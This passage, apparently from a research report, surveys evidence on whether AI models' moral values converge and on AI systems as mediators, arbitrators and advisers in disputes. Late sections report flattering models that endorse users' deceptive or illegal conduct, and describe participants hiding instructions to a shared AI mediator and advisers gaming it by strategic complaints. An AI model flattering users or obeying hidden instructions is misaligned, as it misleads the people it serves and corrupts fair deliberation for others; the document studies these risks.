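| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 | One another | Preferences become more alike |
| Kirgis | 21, from six companies | Average ratings by Americans | Ratings move further from the average |
| Takemoto | 75 configurations | Average choices of people in 233 countries | Choices move closer to the average |

These results can all be true. Most of the more capable models in Kirgis's sample moved in the same direction, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. They could therefore have moved away from the public and towards one another. Kirgis writes that models also differ more from one another as they improve, but his main evidence is their distance from the human average.

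The two comparisons with people also use different questions. Takemoto's dilemmas vary nine factors, including the number of lives at stake and whether the victims are people or pets, but none involves loyalty. A model can agree with the public about whom a car should spare but disagree about employees who mock their company.

A single model can match people's average view on one moral question and differ from it on another. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 older models to rate their agreement with two kinds of statement from 1 to 7. Ordinary people averaged 3.65 and GPT-4 averaged 3.64 on whether people should help others impartially, even when it requires personal sacrifice. People averaged 3.31 and GPT-4 only 2.04 on whether it can be right to harm some people for the greater good. Larger models were generally closer to people on helping,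 but most models, whatever their size, rejected harm more firmly than people do. The models' answers as a whole did not match any established moral theory.

The trend Takemoto found is also slow. Making a model ten times larger reduces its distance from the average human choice by about 21%, so a model a thousand times larger would still be about half as far from that average as the original. Even a model close to the average may not reflect how much people disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models tend to give nearly the same answer every time where human answers are mixed. If 80% of people would spare the younger pedestrian, a model that always does so agrees with the majority but doesn't represent the other 20%.

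Models' measured values may be growing more alike partly because the models understand the questions better. A model that barely follows a dilemma will answer almost at random, and random answers won't correlate with another model's. Suppose two models' real preferences have a correlation of 0.8, but half the variation in each one's measured preferences is noise. The measured correlation will be 0.4. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the measured correlation rises to 0.72, although neither model's values have changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that their weaker models were less decisive and more likely to contradict themselves, so noise probably explains part of the trend they report.

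Even the stronger models' preferences may be less orderly than they appeared. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model that prefers curing a mild illness to opening a park should prefer curing a severe one at least as strongly. The full-size GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41% of comparisons without reasoning first and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. The test is strict, because one slight dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, the results suggest that reasoning before answering makes a model's preferences more consistent and that size alone may not, although two models can each become more consistent without becoming more alike.

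### Letting the same models think for longer

Comparing small models with large ones can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their training. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) came closer by giving 100 moral scenarios to five leading models, each from a different company, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and then with it on. Agreement between the models was 0.78 at the lower setting and 0.79 with reasoning on, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

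The models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios when answering instantly. With reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs on those 21 rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Some rise was likely anyway, because Madur chose these scenarios for the models' disagreement, and a second attempt would probably have produced less of it even without reasoning. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed, so the models must have agreed slightly less often on the other 79.

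This is the most direct evidence on whether reasoning brings models' values together, and it shows little effect. But it is a light test, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 thought for an average of only 33 tokens per scenario, or a couple of dozen words, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. What a model concludes after two sentences is little evidence against the philosophical view that values converge after years of reflection.

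The overall level of agreement depends heavily on the scenarios. Four models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same verdict on identical cases only 71% of the time on average. Agreement on verdicts can also hide disagreement about reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that most models' verdicts closely match those of a majority of people but are based on different moral grounds. The supporters of the new hospital also agreed for different reasons, and they would disagree once those reasons led to different verdicts.

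### Values that developers train in

When two principles conflict, models from different companies often resolve it differently. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 requests that set one reasonable value against another. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI diverged strongly on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. The requests were meant to provoke disagreement, so the count is weak evidence of how often models disagree in everyday use, and a Claude model classified the responses. But the differences between companies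 are what one would expect if developers' choices shape models' values. The models Kirgis studied also clustered by company.

Written principles do not remove the differences. Zhang and colleagues had three leading models judge whether particular answers broke OpenAI's published rules. Any two models agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. One judged a homeschooling science course that left out evolution to be acceptable because it contained nothing false, and another judged the omission itself to be inaccurate.

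*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily training can change a model's values without changing its ability. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on real conversations between people and a chatbot, and another on artificial examples of tasks, then asked both about immigration. The first copy's probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The second became more favourable to immigration, by 15 points. Neither copy scored lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These results roughly fit Bostrom's thesis, though they cover only small models and modest differences of opinion.

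The first copy probably became neutral because GPT-3.5, the chatbot in those conversations, tended to give neutral answers. Models can therefore acquire the same values by learning from one another's output, much as they can acquire the same factual errors. If several companies train on similar conversations, or all want a product that offends few customers, their models will appear to have reached the same moral conclusions.

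Mazeika and colleagues suspect that their models' preferences became more alike because the models were pre-trained on overlapping text. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in style. Models tend to produce the same few metaphors, and this tendency was already present in a model that had no post-training. Fine-tuning strengthened it. Because the study is about style, it supports the pre-training explanation only by analogy.

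The values that models converge on also make it doubtful that reasoning causes the convergence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models 1,000 dollars now or a larger sum later. The larger the model, the more closely its choices followed the typical human pattern of discounting steeply over the first months and more gently after that. Many economists consider this pattern inconsistent, because someone who discounts this way plans to be patient next year and then isn't. The same researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference that the model might deny if asked directly. Such values seem more likely to come from patterns learned from text than from careful reflection.

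Models that start out far apart would provide better evidence that reasoning makes values converge. Developers could train several equally capable models towards opposing views on a question such as how much future people count, then let them reason at length without rewarding any particular conclusion. If the models all reached the same view and kept it when they met new arguments, their agreement would be hard to explain by their training. With today's models, the city's two advisers might both recommend a rate of 1% because their developers had made similar choices. Another company could sell the taxpayers an adviser just as good at hydrology that recommended 5%.

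## AI systems as mediators and referees in human disputes

A council tired of rival AI advisers might ask an AI system to mediate or referee the dispute. A mediator looks for terms that both the riverside owners and the taxpayers will accept. It doesn't need to know how dangerous the river is, and either side can reject its proposal, so a poor mediator may do little harm beyond wasting their time. A referee makes a ruling that the losing side has to obey, so both sides need a reason to trust it before they know who will lose.

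Greater capability could help AI systems both mediate and referee disputes, but not equally. A mediator that understands people better should find acceptable terms sooner, and the parties can judge for themselves whether the terms are acceptable. A referee may become more accurate without the losing party being able to tell. Confirmation from other models might not reassure anyone, since leading models can all agree on a wrong answer.

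### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the mediator on British adults, usually in groups of five.

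Each participant privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the participants do not talk to one another at any stage. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The system uses these predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the leading drafts. The participants then rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to draft revised statements for another vote.

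Suppose five residents write about the flood barrier, and the machine drafts statements A, B and C. It predicts that three residents would rank them A, B, C and the other two C, B, A. Statement A would beat each of the others three to two in a head-to-head vote, so it wins under the usual rules for such elections, even though two residents like it least. Statement B would win under a rule that protected the least satisfied person, because nobody ranks it last. Whoever picks the rule therefore has some influence over what the group appears to agree on.

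In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues attribute most of the AI mediator's success to its simulated election. The model that predicted people's rankings was fairly small and already dated, but it had been trained on real participants' choices, and it did better than a much larger general-purpose model without that training. General capability was therefore not the main reason the mediator did well.

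### What the first experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants. In one of them, 75 groups each included a human mediator, who also wrote a statement for the group. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest win given that the human mediators were not professionals. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they could not revise their statements after hearing criticism. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while the mediators took minutes.

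Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original about two thirds of the time. To check that participants weren't just favouring the version they had worked on, Tessler and colleagues gave another set of groups some revisions that used their criticisms and some that ignored them. These groups ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

The groups were also less divided afterwards. The gap between the percentage of members on the majority side and the percentage on the minority side, which is 60 points in a group split four to one, grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not change, but those members couldn't reply to each other, so the comparison does not show that the machine works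 better than a conversation. Groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the method matters more than who or what carries it out.

Much of what the machine produced was closer to a settlement than to a convergence of views. In surveys after each question, participants said their view had moved towards the group's 30% of the time and had not changed 60% of the time.

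In 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the British population used an AI mediator to discuss nine national issues over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups' opinions shifted more when the mediator's statements leaned one way. But all the groups used the mediator, so the experiment can't show whether their opinions would have shifted in the same direction without it.

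### Whether shared wording is deliberation

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people deliberate by meeting their opponents, getting annoyed with them and learning what they care about, and that finding words people will endorse is not deliberation. The experiments measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. Sætra also worries that people who think AI is neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

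Other critics question the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. Choosing between statements A and B in the example is a political decision that can look like a technical one.

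Tessler and colleagues reply that they use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they personally believe it. A group statement can also record what the group disagrees about, leaving a vote or a negotiation to settle it. People may be franker when nobody else is watching. Meeting in person benefits only those in the room, but a decision may affect many thousands of people, too many to fit in one room. They say it is still an open question whether a proposal lasts without personal trust behind it.

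The opinion changes also suggest that the machine does more than produce wording. Sætra's objection is still serious for disputes in which the parties have to keep a bargain for years. The owners and the taxpayers might both endorse a statement that the city should protect residents "at a fair cost", then discover when the first bill arrives that they meant different things by "fair". Tessler and colleagues expect this danger to grow with the size of the group, because the statements that thousands of people approve may be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. Participants could then check what had happened to their own table's statement.

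### Facilitators that changed the decision

A later Google DeepMind experiment put AI systems into live conversations. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people hold five-minute discussions in groups of three about how to divide real money between charities. In the larger of two studies, groups talked once without help, once with an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, and once with one that asked questions when, for example, people agreed too quickly.

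Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. It had little room to rise, because groups already scored about 91 out of 100 after their first discussion, and participants knew that agreeing more would give their group more say over the money. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which used a different method on more divisive questions.

The participants preferred having a facilitator anyway. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the balance of who spoke hardly changed. The facilitators also affected where the money went, which measures of agreement and satisfaction alone would have missed. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but the differences are too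 large to attribute easily to chance. From the transcripts, they suspect that facilitators made unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them.

Results from more heated disputes have also been encouraging. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites Israeli-Palestinian peace dialogues in which language models cut the time needed from months to hours, and 84% to 96% of participants agreed with statements such as a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages. But people who join a peace dialogue are probably more willing to agree than most, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than carrying it out.

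An AI system can also moderate opinions without seeking agreement. *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 Americans, some of whom answered an AI system's questions about the reasons for their own views. On a proposed gun rule concerning mental health, answering these questions moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing did. This is a little surprising, because thinking of reasons for one's own side often hardens an opinion. Explaining those reasons to a questioner may show people how weak some of them are.

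### AI systems as members of the group

An AI system that merely takes part in a group can also affect what the group agrees on. In an experiment from September 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe an abstract shape made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, participants were paired at random, wrote descriptions and saw how similar theirs was to their partner's. Some of the participants were AI agents. The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round, where 1 would mean they were all the same:

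| Share of agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, but a larger minority hindered agreement. Groups with a majority of agents also agreed, but on the agents' kind of description. The group with 12.5% agents tended to describe something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with 75% agents listed triangles and squares. In every group with at least one-third agents, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the agents moved towards theirs.

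The agents had this influence without arguing for anything. They ran on the same model, so their descriptions were alike from the start, and the agents changed their descriptions less than people did. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model for a third of the group, the agents had less influence and the final similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The weaker model's descriptions were too inconsistent to attract anyone. Here, greater capability gave the agents more influence, though their descriptions were no more correct than the rabbit.

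People were less willing to copy a partner they thought was an AI, except in the group where 75% of members were agents. But people in that group were less satisfied with the final description than people in the group with few agents. Judging only by how similar the descriptions were, an observer would have thought the two groups were equally satisfied.

These results need to be replicated. The statistics imply that each condition had only one group, so some of the differences between conditions may come from the particular people in each group. Participants also had no stake in the shape, and residents would presumably argue harder over their own money. Still, if eight members of a 24-person citizens' panel relied on the same AI model, their similar opinions could influence the panel without any of them planning it.

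### Political discussion online

People who use AI systems to write for them may become more polite without moving closer in their views. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, by enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less hostile and less toxic.

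The polarisation probably arose because chatbots tend to agree with whatever they are given. Comments that showed signs of AI help echoed the post they were answering more than other comments did. Echoing a post softens a reply to an opponent and strengthens a reply to an ally, and the second effect was larger. The polarisation was concentrated among occasional users, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI help. Civility improved more widely, even in comments that people seemed to have written themselves.

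Wang and colleagues could only estimate which comments involved AI, and because everybody got access to ChatGPT at once, they had no comparable group without it. They tried to rule out other causes, such as the 2022 American elections. They also measured political leaning by how much comments used the phrases of each party's members of Congress. A chatbot that turns a blunt remark into formal political prose might raise that score without making the opinion more extreme. The results are therefore better evidence that people's posts changed than that their beliefs did.

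### What AI can and cannot settle in a legal dispute

Legal disputes show more clearly which disagreements a capable AI system can remove. The owners and the taxpayers both claimed the 100 million euro flood grant. The owners put their chance of winning at 70%, and the taxpayers put theirs at 60%. They couldn't settle because these estimates added up to 130%, and a settlement was possible only if the total was 120% or less.

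Suppose the owners were so confident because they had relied on a rule that the state repealed last year. An AI system could point this out in seconds, and neither side would have to trust it because both could check the statute. If the owners' estimate then fell to 55%, the total would be 115% and a deal would be possible.

Now suppose the grant belongs to whichever side telephoned the ministry first, and each side swears that it did. Legal reasoning can't reveal who called first. A capable system might usefully ask for the telephone records, but then the records would settle the question. If nobody kept any, the system could only estimate who called first from how believable the two stories are, and the loser would have little reason to accept that estimate.

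Even if the parties agree completely on the law and the facts, they still have to divide the money. When both sides put the owners' chance at 55%, they could accept any split that gave the owners between 45 and 65 million. A mediator could propose 55 million, but it could not show the taxpayers that 46 million would be a mistake, because the lower figure would be better for them. The parties may also disagree about which rule should decide such cases, such as whether the money should go to those with the most damage or those with the least savings. An AI system could know every existing rule without knowing which is fairest.

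The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which resolves disputes outside the courts, has used an AI system as an arbitrator since November 2025. It began with an easy class of cases, and the system handles only two-party disputes that rely entirely on documents (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It therefore never has to decide whether a witness in the room is lying. The system was trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*). This should help it rule as human arbitrators have, which includes repeating any errors they made consistently.

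The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitration procedure gives the losing party several reasons to accept the result. Both parties must choose the AI arbitrator, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* explains. The association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) adds that the parties check whether the system has understood their case, and a human arbitrator then reviews the draft decision, revises it if necessary and signs it. This review is most useful if the human is willing to overrule a well-written draft.

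Trust also depends on what the dispute is about. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* found in two samples that people's willingness to let an AI system decide varied with the kind of case, particularly with whether the dispute was personal or involved institutions. Divorcing parents might therefore reject an AI referee that builders accept, even if it were equally accurate for both.

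### When each side brings its own adviser

A mediator or referee serves both sides, but many people will first take their quarrel to a chatbot that has only their account of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that they were 25% more convinced they were right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than people who had talked to a non-flattering model.

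Flattery from an AI adviser could keep people from settling a dispute that they would otherwise have settled. If the owners think they have a 60% chance of getting the flood grant and the taxpayers think they have a 50% chance of blocking it, they can make a deal. If a flattering adviser adds ten points to each estimate, the total rises from 110% to 130% and they go to court. The cause is flattery rather than capability, and the experiments show that a model can advise people without flattering them. But participants trusted the flattering models more, and Stanford University (2026) reports that they were more likely to want to use them again. A company that sells advice therefore has a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery.

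AI advisers also make it easier to go to court. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts. The share brought by people without a lawyer had been around 11% for about two decades, but reached 16.8% by 2025. *The New Pro Se* found almost the same rise. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a complaint is mostly a well-organised story, and absent in complex areas such as patents. These cases did not end any sooner, and by mid-2025 they were producing more than two and a half times as many filings and other court entries in their first six months as similar cases had before capable chatbots.

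Shah and Levy ran detection software on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, but they do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in filings by people without lawyers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such software suspect and objects to treating people who can't afford a lawyer as a burden. The software raised only one false alarm in 800 complaints from before chatbots were common, so it probably detected a real increase in AI-written text. The objection about burden is harder to dismiss, because some of the new cases may be good claims that people could not previously afford to bring. However, Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is still very rare for someone without a lawyer to win.

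Private advisers could also learn to manipulate a shared mediator. The Habermas Machine is built on the assumption that people state their opinions sincerely. It combines people's rankings instead of adding up how strongly they feel, partly because this leaves them less to gain by exaggerating, but an adviser can still misstate what its client would accept. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* examines a cruder method, in which participants hide instructions to the AI system in their contributions. The risk may grow if people stop writing their own contributions, as in *Habermolt* (2026), where AI representatives deliberate for them.

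The original experiments suggest one tactic that an adviser might discover. On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group, and the machine's first statements gave minority opinions almost the same weight. After the participants criticized those statements, the weight rose to 36%. This is useful when the complaints are sincere, but an adviser working for the riverside owners might conclude that its client should always complain about the first draft, and the taxpayers' adviser would presumably reach the same conclusion for its own client.
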